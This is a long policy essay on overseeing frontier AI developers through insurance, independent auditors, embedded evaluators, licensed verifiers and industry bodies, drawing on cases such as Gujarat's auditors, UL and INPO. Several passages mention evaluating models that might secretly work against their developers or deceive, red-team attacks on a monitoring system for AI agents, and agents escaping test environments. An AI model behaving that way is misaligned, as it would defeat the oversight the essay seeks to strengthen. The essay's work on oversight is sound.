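| Step | Who can take it | New law? |
|---|---|---|
| Require a supplier or borrower to carry AI cover | A customer or lender | No |
| Put the same requirement in a government contract | An agency | No, if it relates to the purchase |
| Form a mutual insurer | Developers, with a state license | Probably not |
| Make every frontier developer buy cover | Congress or a state legislature | Yes |
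| Bar captives, or force insurers into a pool | Congress or a state legislature | Yes |
| Put federal money behind the largest losses | Congress | Yes |

Customers can require insurance most easily, since businesses already ask many suppliers for proof of it. A hospital buying an AI tool should also ask for the policy's exclusions, because the usual one-page certificate may not list them. It should require cover for the harms it cares about, such as patient injury, and notice if the insurer cancels. It can also ask for the results of any safety tests the insurer required.

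The hospital should also check the supplier's liability cap. Under OpenAI's standard terms, the company owes a business customer no more than the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Liability insurance pays only what the supplier legally owes, so a $25 million policy is of little use to a hospital that has agreed to a $200,000 cap.

Lenders can make insurance a condition of a loan, as they often do for buildings. An agency can require it in a contract, but it should consider small vendors when setting the amount. For the small software firm in the contracts example, the $167,000 premium would take about 40% of its profit from federal sales.

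Anyone who requires insurance as a safety condition should plan for insurers to stop offering it. After the September 2001 attacks, construction projects stalled because banks required terrorism cover that nobody would sell. A contract can avoid this problem by letting a supplier that loses its cover keep working until it finds another insurer, provided it sets aside money for claims and pays for an independent safety test.

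## Choosing and paying independent auditors and certifiers

Insurers, customers and company boards often need an outside specialist to tell them whether a developer's safety measures work. Under the White House accord, six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. But the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

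### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Someone measures what a system does | Counting how often a model helps with a cyberattack |
| Audit | An outsider checks a claim or an organization against criteria and gives an opinion | Checking whether a developer ran every test its safety framework promises |
| Certification | A certifier formally states that a product or company meets the criteria, and can withdraw the statement | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
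| Accreditation | A higher body checks and approves the auditors or certifiers | A national board approving the firms that issue those certificates |

The accord accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, although they do different work. An evaluator can publish an alarming result without judging whether it is acceptable, but a certifier must make that judgment and so needs a pass mark agreed in advance.

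### What to audit, and against what criteria

An auditor can examine a model, a process or a claim. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in frontier models, has examined all three. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. One of its employees and a colleague from another nonprofit spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. METR also used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees to review a 2025 report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage its work.

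Testing only finished models misses some of the danger, because developers use their most advanced agents internally before releasing them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore assessed whole companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. An evaluator can also miss problems by testing a model without the software that lets it act as an agent. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said better software of this kind could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

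Finding criteria is harder. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outsiders to investigate and produce new evidence instead. This seems right for loss of control, which has no settled test. But an auditor can already check whether a company kept its logs, limited access to its model weights or ran the tests it promised. Buyers should be suspicious of a certificate that claims to cover both loss of control and these routine checks.

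Criteria may achieve little if nobody outside the industry checks whether companies meet them. American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but for years the program had no outside audits and no real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other companies, using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Members improved no faster than other companies and may have improved more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program.

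Companies chose whether to join, so hidden differences between members and others could explain part of these results. Still, Responsible Care has lasted more than 35 years, and for much of that time there was little sign that it reduced pollution. Few people oppose a program that requires little of its members. The trade association began requiring outside certification in 2005.

### The access developers gave in late 2026

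On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) connects the arrangement to the accord. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 and, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also presents them as fulfilling the accord.

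| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, records and staff, within an agreed scope | Left to each company |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Not specified |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information | Not specified |
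| Funding | METR's own fundraising, plus access and tokens (units of model use) from AI companies | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing | The company pays |
| Who can end it | Anthropic or METR | OpenAI has to agree to any extension or wider access | The company, within the terms of its contract |

Each of OpenAI's assessors has a different task:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
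|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; can't publish results on internal-only models |
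| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the pilots fall well short of this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Nightingale researchers also said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

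OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The pilots do let outsiders read some models' raw reasoning and inspect training records, which few had seen before. Apollo and Transluce can also tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the pilot.

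Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR's staff have comparable access but not comparable authority, since a bank can't legally remove its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, has close social ties to the company and has only powers that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them.

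Gyges is right about the lack of authority, but a check can be useful without it. Anthropic would have to explain publicly why it had removed METR, and the removal would look worst just after an unfavorable report. That makes sudden removal less likely, although a company under severe financial pressure might accept the embarrassment.

### Whether staff can speak freely

Employees can tell an evaluator which documents to ask for and which tests their colleagues distrust. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. According to Von Arx, only two of the four assessors at OpenAI seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.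 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Some of this is reasonable, because one employee's casual remark may be wrong, and an assessor who published it as fact would mislead people. But the approved list lets the company under review influence whom the assessor hears from.

OpenAI's staff also had a recent reason to be careful. On October 9, five weeks before the pilots were announced, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting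 its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence from the investigation. Either way, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. California's SB 53 offers limited help because it protects employees who tell public authorities or certain people inside the company about serious dangers, but not those who tell a private evaluator. A developer that wants honest interviews should put in writing what staff may share with the evaluator and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

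### Who picks the auditor and who pays

Suppose an auditor earns $400,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the work for four more years. If a critical report would lose it the client, reporting honestly would cost it $1.6 million. If a falsely favorable report has a 5% chance of being exposed, the auditor would have to lose more than $32 million upon exposure for honesty to be more profitable. Regular rechecks that raised the chance to 20% would lower that threshold to $8 million. If someone other than the developer assigned the auditor each year, regardless of what it had reported, a critical report would not cost it any work.

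Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this idea in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The state required highly polluting plants to have yearly audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
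2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
3. Independent staff repeated some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better people.

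This experiment is the strongest evidence on how to pay auditors, because plants were assigned by lottery. But the researchers changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Repeating a measurement is also much easier for smoke than for a model's tendency to deceive. And the state regulator could close a plant that failed, while no American regulator has clear authority to withdraw a frontier model that fails an audit.

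Developers still mostly use the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. It said pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. It plans to propose, by December 15, ways for governments to support evaluators.

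Developers could create a pooled fund without waiting for a government. If the six accord companies each paid $10 million a year, the fund would receive $60 million a year. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. An administrator who doesn't work for any of the companies could keep a list of qualified auditors for each subject and choose from it by lottery. With only a handful of qualified groups, the same auditor would often be chosen again, so the fund should also pay a second team to repeat a sample of the work.

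Refusing payment, as Transluce has, removes one source of pressure on an evaluator. But the evaluator may still depend on access from the company it evaluates, and may lose its most interesting work if that company is unhappy.

### Who sees the report

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just information in the set categories it had described in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

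A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter on December 4, White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, declined to provide the full report or the missing information. White acknowledged that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other companies accelerate their AI development. This is a serious concern, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger METR was investigating. But without the details, legislators have to rely on METR's judgment about a finding that might justify a new law.

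Cotra argues for publishing evidence because outside scientists can then judge the evaluators as well as the company, which makes it harder for a developer to choose an overly friendly evaluator. When evidence has to stay secret, someone independent of both the developer and the auditor should read the full version. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than sending them only to managers, but the committee still belongs to the organization under review. A government testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models, would be more independent.

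An auditor can also evaluate a company's redactions. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report, METR (2026) examined what the company had removed and whether its stated reasons justified the removals. Every audit contract should allow this, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a failure.

### Who audits the auditor

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how delegated certification can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do part of its certification work, since it can't match their numbers or knowledge. Under the system it used for the MAX, Boeing chose, paid and managed these employees.

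During development, Boeing made an automatic system more powerful. The system could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and important FAA officials didn't know the full extent of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A House committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about safety problems but hadn't passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

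The FAA lost track of what was happening with the 737 MAX, despite having legal authority over it, because the people who understood the plane best worked for Boeing. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the FAA's behalf. An AI agency that relied on private auditors would need its own experts, at least enough to repeat some tests and question the results.

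Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has had a much better record. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who wanted to know which electrical products were fire hazards. It tested products and, from 1906, let manufacturers put its label on those that passed. Manufacturers' fees gradually replaced the insurers' money.

Once manufacturers were paying UL, several things discouraged it from becoming as lenient as Gujarat's auditors. Its inspectors made unannounced visits to factories, so a company couldn't pass with one good sample and then sell something cheaper. UL owned the label and could withdraw it. Insurers, shops and local building inspectors relied on the label and had reason to abandon it if labeled products kept catching fire. Because so many separate groups wanted the label, no president could end the system by revoking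 an order. Federal workplace rules later required approved testing for much electrical equipment, but by then UL had been operating for decades.

AI certifiers can copy the surprise inspections and the power to withdraw a certificate more easily than the feedback. When a faulty lamp causes a fire, an investigator can trace the fire to the lamp, but a careless AI certifier might go undetected for years if the disaster it should have prevented is rare.

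Accreditation helps fill this gap. An accreditation body that doesn't compete with auditors for clients checks their skills, finances and methods, and can suspend them. Firms that certify management systems already have such accreditation, but evaluators of frontier models have nothing as established. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum operating conditions for evaluations, known as AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Reporting against a standard is a useful start, but nobody yet withdraws a license from an evaluator that falls short.

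Any such check should cover security, because an evaluator holding several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR reported two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Licensed verifiers and regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every developer would have to buy services from one of these regulators, but could choose which. The government would check the regulators' results and revoke the licenses of any that failed.

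Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the speed and technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules. They argue that private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and could work in several countries at once.

Proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs) use the same division of labor, but some make certification optional. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state attorney general approve private certifiers and that certified developers receive some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would give companies a reason to seek certification without a mandate, but it would also weaken the lawsuits that might otherwise expose a bad certifier.

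Critics worry most that developers would shop for the most lenient verifier. Car inspections provide good evidence for this concern. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 sites in New York State. Sites with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and customers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would revoke the licenses of lenient regulators. But New York also licenses its inspection sites, so licensing alone isn't enough to prevent leniency.

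How the government pays the verifiers also matters. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modeled a regulatory market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). In their model, paying private regulators only when they caught unsafe behavior worked badly. Companies adjusted to how hard the regulators were looking, which discouraged the regulators from developing better methods. Paying them regularly, and withholding the money if they missed something they should have found, worked better. This result is theoretical and assumes that the government eventually learns what a regulator missed.

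That assumption is the hardest part of the proposal. A government can count car accidents, but it can't measure a verifier's success at preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. It could instead count smaller failures, such as agents escaping test environments, or hire a second team to look for dangers the verifier overlooked. Both would help, but neither would show how well the verifier handles the worst risks. Insurers, the alternative to hired verifiers, have the same trouble with rare disasters.

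Capture is another danger, because verifiers would depend on a few rich companies for fees and future jobs, and together they might lobby against stricter outcomes. Supporters can reply that government agencies get captured too, and that having several verifiers at least allows comparison. This reply is reasonable if the agency publishes each verifier's record, but weaker if three firms with the same clients control the market.

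There may also be too few experts. METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and many of the people who could join it can earn far more at a developer. A licensing law would create steady demand, which should attract more people over time. Until then, requiring every developer to have a full audit each quarter would probably produce shallow audits, so it would be better to start with the few largest developers. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor also argues for common rules because they keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

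Licensing can also be used as a political tool. A hostile administration could revoke the license of a verifier that criticized a favored company, or license one that passes every company it reviews. The law could reduce this danger by requiring the government to publish its reasons and allow a court appeal before a license ends, and by letting states recognize verifiers on their own.

### What can start without a licensing law

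Only a legislature can force an unwilling developer to accept an auditor, give that auditor a right of access the company can't withdraw, or protect certified companies from lawsuits. A state legislature could do much of this for developers that operate in the state, unless Congress preempts it. But developers could use contracts to start making all the changes that Duflo and colleagues made in Gujarat. Developers can pay into a common fund and accept auditors chosen by lottery. A board committee can hire the auditor, so that the managers under review don't choose it. Customers can ask to see the audit's scope, the auditor's other business with the developer and a list of redactions before they buy.

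The accord companies are writing their auditors' contracts now, and could include a term like this:

> The auditor's engagement lasts three years. The company may end it early only after 90 days' public notice with reasons, and the auditor may publish a reply. The auditor will give its full report to the board committee and to the outside reader named below, and will mark every redaction in the public version. Employees may speak to the auditor without prior approval, and the company will not punish them for doing so in good faith.

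The notice period would let customers and state officials react before the auditor left. The company could still break the contract and pay damages, but it couldn't end the audit quietly.

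## Combining the mechanisms

An auditor with a secure contract can report that a developer broke its promises, but it can't fine anyone. Most of the other mechanisms that need no new federal law have gaps too, so oversight has to combine several of them. The hard part is choosing mechanisms that won't all fail for the same reason.

### What each breakdown would damage

This table rates how much each of the five breakdowns would damage each mechanism. The ratings are judgments based on how the mechanisms have fared so far.

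| Mechanism | No new federal law | Agencies lose staff or money | New president reverses policy | Officials target disliked companies | Congress overrides state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential orders and company commitments | Little | Some | Severe | Some | Little |
| Existing federal agency powers | Some | Severe | Some | Severe | Little |
| Federal contract terms | Little | Some | Some | Severe | Little |
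| State AI safety laws | Little | Little | Little | Some | Severe |
| State consumer protection laws | Little | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| EU AI Act | Little | Little | Some | Little | Little |
| Technical standards | Little | Some | Some | Some | Little |
| Lawsuits by injured people | Little | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Insurance | Some | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Private audits | Some | Little | Little | Little | Little |

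Private audits look safest in the table, which measures survival rather than usefulness. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, for example, lasted for decades with little sign that it reduced pollution. The table works better as a way to find mechanisms with different weaknesses. State AI laws and federal agency powers make a good pair, because no single breakdown would severely damage both.

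The three top-rated federal mechanisms, which are the White House accord, the FTC's investigations and the Pentagon's contracts, all depend partly on a few people whom the president can dismiss. Their ratings don't reflect this overlap. Stan reported that the vice chairs of the task force behind the accord include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. A developer that answers to all three mechanisms therefore has something close to a single overseer.

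### What each mechanism depends on

Some mechanisms also need one another:

| Mechanism | What it needs | What happens without it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | Courts that hold developers liable | Developers have little reason to buy cover | A guarantee that pays customers when a model underperforms |
| Certification | A standard with a pass mark | Each certifier decides what its certificate means | Published test results with no pass mark |
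| Contract terms | A buyer willing to enforce them | The vendor can ignore them | The same terms in many buyers' contracts |
| Lawsuits | Evidence, and a defendant who can pay | Victims can't prove their case or collect damages | Employees' testimony; claims against wealthier suppliers |
| Deception cases | A specific public claim by the company | Officials have to argue that the product itself is unfair | Disclosures that state law requires |
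| Technical standards | Experts with time to revise them | The tests go out of date | A successor body named in advance |

Insurance and lawsuits support each other. Insurers sell liability cover because courts award damages, and victims can collect large damages because defendants have insurance. If Congress shielded AI developers from lawsuits, as it did gun makers, insurers would lose most of their reason to inspect the developers. Some developers would then have less reason to pay for audits, since a good audit would no longer lower their premiums.

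The accord also depends on someone publishing criteria for its external auditors. Until that happens, the six companies could hire six auditors who check different things.

Nearly every mechanism also relies on records the developer creates. If those records are false or missing, the auditor, the insurer, the state and the customer could all reach the same wrong conclusion.

### The effect of a shared support

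Suppose four mechanisms each have a 70% chance of working in a crisis. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.3^4, or 0.8%, so at least one works 99% of the time.

Now suppose all four need the developer's records, which are reliable 80% of the time. Whenever the records fail, everything fails, so the chance that at least one mechanism works can't exceed 80%. In the table, each mechanism still works 70% of the time overall, which means it works 87.5% of the time when its support holds:

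| Arrangement | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Four independent mechanisms | 99% |
| Four mechanisms with one shared support | 80% |
| Ten mechanisms with the same shared support | 80% |
| Two pairs, each with its own support | 95% |

Adding a second support gains 15 percentage points, while adding six more mechanisms to the first gains almost nothing. A designer whose auditor and insurer both read the developer's records should therefore look next for a different source of information, such as customers' own logs or a protected channel for employees.

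For technical safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise recommends several independent, overlapping layers of defense, so that if one fails, others still work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they always fail together, the chance of a safety failure is still 10%.

The 99% figure is too optimistic, because one surviving mechanism may do only one of oversight's four jobs. If each job has its own mechanism, and each mechanism independently works 70% of the time, all four jobs get done only 24% of the time. Adding a second such mechanism for each job raises this to 69%, and adding a third raises it to 90%.

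### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator:

1. Inspectors from INPO, joined by staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years.
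2. They grade the plant from 1 to 5 and brief the company's chief executive.
3. INPO sends its reports to an insurer owned by the industry, and the results affect what the company pays for cover.
4. If INPO finds a violation of federal rules, it tells the company. If the company doesn't report the violation, INPO has to make sure the NRC hears about it.
5. If the company won't fix a serious problem, INPO can go to its board and eventually suspend its membership.

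No law requires companies to join INPO, but every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant belongs. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. The companies also have a direct interest in one another's safety, because the nuclear liability law makes them share the cost of a major accident at any plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator still matters. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), INPO had pressed the plant's owner to improve for years with little success. The company listened only after the NRC shut the plant down in March 1987, having learned that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left.

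INPO reports that industrial accidents and workers' radiation doses are near record lows, and that the median plant is available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO says the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures. These are INPO's own figures, and it keeps its plant reports confidential, so outsiders can't easily check them.

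Two overseers can also miss the same danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both INPO, the industry's own oversight body, and the NRC, the federal regulator, had inspected the plant while the damage was growing.

The public half of this arrangement is now changing. Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to review all its rules, and more than 25 rulemakings are under way, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). Simpler rules aren't necessarily weaker, but if they are, INPO's warnings will have less regulatory backing.

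AI developers could set up an institute like INPO without a law, but they would have to spend far more than anyone now spends on checking them. INPO has a budget of about $110 million and a staff of roughly 375 for 22 member companies. An inspection takes five to six weeks in all, according to the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, quoted in NEI Nuclear Notes' *BP Spill Commission Recommends Self-Regulator for Oil Industry Based on Nuclear Model* (2011). The commission urged oil companies to create a similar body to complement regulation. They did, but inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying group. INPO avoids promoting nuclear power because that could damage its credibility, and an AI institute should likewise avoid promoting AI.

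### The Bangladesh factory safety accord

Brands and unions created the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh in May 2013 in response to the Rana Plaza building collapse, which had killed 1,138 people the month before (Thomas, Hlavkova and El-Hosseny, *Bangladesh Accord arbitrations signal new beginnings*). According to Covington (2018), the unions' law firm, about 200 brands and retailers from more than 20 countries signed the Accord, which covered over 1,600 suppliers.

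The Bangladesh Accord, unlike the White House accord, was a binding contract between brands and unions. Inspectors listed each factory's hazards and set deadlines for repairs. Brands had to make their suppliers meet the deadlines, and had to agree on commercial terms with them that made the repairs affordable. A union that thought a brand had broken the agreement could complain to a committee of brands and unions, chaired by a representative of the International Labour Organization. Either side could then appeal to arbitrators through the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*.

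The unions took two brands to arbitration in 2016, and both cases ended in July 2018 after settlements. The brands paid more than $2.3 million toward factory repairs, UNI Global Union reported. So outsiders could hold companies to a private safety promise without relying on Bangladesh's government. But the cases took about two years, and keeping the brands' names secret protected them from much of the embarrassment.

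By the end of 2018, the accord reported that factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards found in their first inspections. It's unclear how much the threat of arbitration contributed. A rival program run by mostly North American brands, including Walmart and Gap, reported a similar repair rate even though it didn't let unions take brands to arbitration. Many factories belonged to both programs, so the repairs can't be credited entirely to either one. Regular inspections and the threat of losing orders may have mattered more than arbitration.

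The accord also had to survive political opposition. Under pressure from Bangladesh's courts and factory owners, it handed its inspections to a local council in 2020 and gave the owners a share of control. Brands and unions kept their commitments in force by signing a new binding agreement the following year, but the inspectors lost some of their independence.

The signers of the White House accord could copy the contract. They would need a counterparty with the right to bring claims, perhaps a nonprofit that represents large customers. The agreement should let arbitrators order a quick remedy and require them to publish their decisions.

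### One developer, from the first month to a new president

Consider a hypothetical frontier developer in California with $20 billion in annual revenue. It has signed the White House accord, and its customers include federal agencies, hospitals and banks. The design gives each job to a different enforcer where possible:

| Job | Main instrument | Who enforces it | Warning sign | What takes over |
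|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | The safety framework that California law makes the developer publish and follow | California's attorney general | Firm promises become "may consider" | The original promises, copied into customers' contracts |
| Finding out what happens | Incident reports to California and New York | State officials | Customers learn of an incident that the states never heard about | Employees' reports; the EU's power to demand documents |
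| Checking the information | An external auditor with a three-year contract | The board's safety committee | A late audit, or a sharp rise in redactions | Tests that the insurer requires |
| Penalizing failure | Payments that customers can withhold | Each customer | Customers repeatedly waive the penalty | State deception suits and private lawsuits |

Oversight in the first month relies mostly on contracts because they are the fastest to set up. The developer has to hire its auditor by December 31, 2026 anyway. A three-year contract signed then would run until the end of 2029, past the next inauguration on January 20, 2029.

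Meanwhile, customers can start adding a contract clause that lets them withhold 10% of each payment while a required safety report is missing. A hospital that spends $1 million a year could withhold $100,000, which the developer would barely notice. If customers who together spend $2 billion a year used the clause, they could withhold $200 million. Each customer should decide separately whether to adopt it, because a joint agreement could raise antitrust problems.

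By the end of January, any customer should be able to find out who the auditor is, which models the audit covers and when the audit will end. If the developer can't answer, customers should treat the promise as already failing and ask for a date in writing.

The rest of the first year is for adding support from outside the developer. New York's incident reporting starts on January 1, 2027. Customers' contracts can require reports on more kinds of events than state law does, including any escape from a test environment. The developer would send the same report to its customers, auditor and insurer, so that they would know about an incident even if one office were closed. A $300 million insurance policy might cost the developer $18 million to $30 million a year at the prices insurers have suggested.

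The auditor publishes its first conclusions by June 30. The developer and its customers should also run a drill in which they pretend every federal office has closed, send a test incident report and see who acts on it. A drill costs little and could reveal, for example, that the only person who reads the reports is a federal contracting officer who would be on furlough.

Preparation for the change of administration should start by mid-2028. Customers can renew contracts that expire around the inauguration, and the board can repeat the six-question durability test on each mechanism. A new president could abandon the accord on the first day, and GSA could stop adding its AI clause to new contracts soon afterward. State enforcement should be steadier because California and New York elected attorneys general in November 2026 and aren't due to elect them again until 2030.

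If the new administration is hostile to oversight, the state reports, customer contracts and audit continue. If Congress also preempts state AI laws, the promises copied into contracts replace California's framework law, and deception suits will probably still be possible. If the new administration wants stronger oversight, the private arrangements should stay in place until the administration's replacements for them have produced at least one public result.

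A serious gap in the design is that nobody has clear authority to stop the developer from releasing a dangerous model in the United States. Customers can refuse to use it, an insurer can decline to cover it, and a state can ask a judge to intervene, but these steps may all come too late. The design is much better at revealing and punishing carelessness than at preventing a catastrophe.

### Whether voluntary measures delay legislation

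If companies appear to be solving a problem themselves, voters and officials may stop asking for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2018). They asked people whether they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described voluntary efforts by companies and asked again. In different versions, companies promised containers with 30% or 70% recycled content, and either half the industry or all of it took part.

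Malhotra (2019) summarizes simulations based on the results:

| What companies did | How often supporters of strict rules prevailed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The whole industry made a weak promise | 16% |
| The whole industry made a strong promise | 4% |

A weak promise caused most of the drop in support for regulation, as long as every company joined. This should worry supporters of the White House accord, which requires little and has been signed by most of the leading American developers. But the simulations were about environmental rules, and survey answers don't determine what Congress passes.

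In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) modeled the choices of companies, activists and a regulator. They found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

Voluntary action can also build support for a law. Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of practices such as cage-free egg farming. News that companies had changed their practices could increase support for making the change compulsory, though the effect depended on people's politics.

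Both outcomes have happened before. Film studios have rated their own movies since 1968, and Congress has never replaced the system with a law. The vaping company Juul restricted its sales of sweet flavors in 2018, but federal regulators acted against most flavored cartridges just over a year later. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange paid for outside audits before Congress required audited accounts in 1933, and FedRAMP ran for eleven years before Congress wrote it into law.

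AI developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and two years later California required large developers to publish and follow them. The voluntary practice gave legislators a model and made it harder for the industry to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. It also shaped the law, which still lets companies write their own frameworks.

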